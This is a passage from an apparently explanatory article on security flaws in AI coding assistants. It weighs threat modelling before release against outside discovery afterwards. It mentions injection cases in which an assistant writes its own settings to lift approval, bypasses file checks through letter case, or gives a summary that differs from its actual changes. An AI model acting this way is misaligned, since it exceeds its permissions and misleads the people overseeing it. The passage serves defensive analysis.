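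Testers could catch more of this by running the finished program on an isolated machine, opening any pages it produces and watching for unexpected connections. They should also compare the assistant's summary with its actual changes, since the two differed in Pillar's attack. These checks could still miss code that waits for a certain date or a particular customer.

### Threat modelling or discovery after release

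Rehberger, who found the Copilot flaw, argues on Embrace The Red that makers should easily catch such flaws through threat modelling. His discovery supports this, because he began by asking which project settings become dangerous if Copilot can write files without approval. Microsoft could have asked the same question before release, without running any injection tests.

Several other flaws were just as foreseeable. Microsoft had fixed the Git problem in VS Code five years before GitSpawn, and outsiders kept finding the same mistakes independently, so the makers could probably have found them first.

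But the same Embrace The Red article describes an assistant's ability to change its own settings as a pattern "that might be overlooked", and says that Rehberger had written about it in another assistant, Amp, only days before. A flaw can be easy to miss until someone describes it. Some of the later flaws also depended on details that a threat model would probably not include. For example, a designer could correctly decide to protect Cursor's MCP file and still overlook how the check handled capital letters.

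Relying partly on finding flaws after release can therefore be reasonable. Outside researchers try combinations that a product's own developers would not think of, and makers can often fix a flaw quickly, as Cursor did with CurXecute. This works less well when a maker doesn't act, as happened with the project-loading flaw that Mindgard reported to Cursor. It also leaves users exposed to anyone who finds a flaw first and keeps quiet, as apparently happened at Cline.

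Rehberger is right about the auto-approve flaw and others like it, where one feature can write a file that another feature takes its permissions from. Makers can and should list such pairs of features before release. Outsiders will probably still need to find flaws that depend on file names, links or obscure Git settings, but makers can turn each discovery into a permanent automatic test. For example, Anthropic would have caught the Git flaw that came back in Claude Code if it had tested every release by opening a folder with hostile Git settings.
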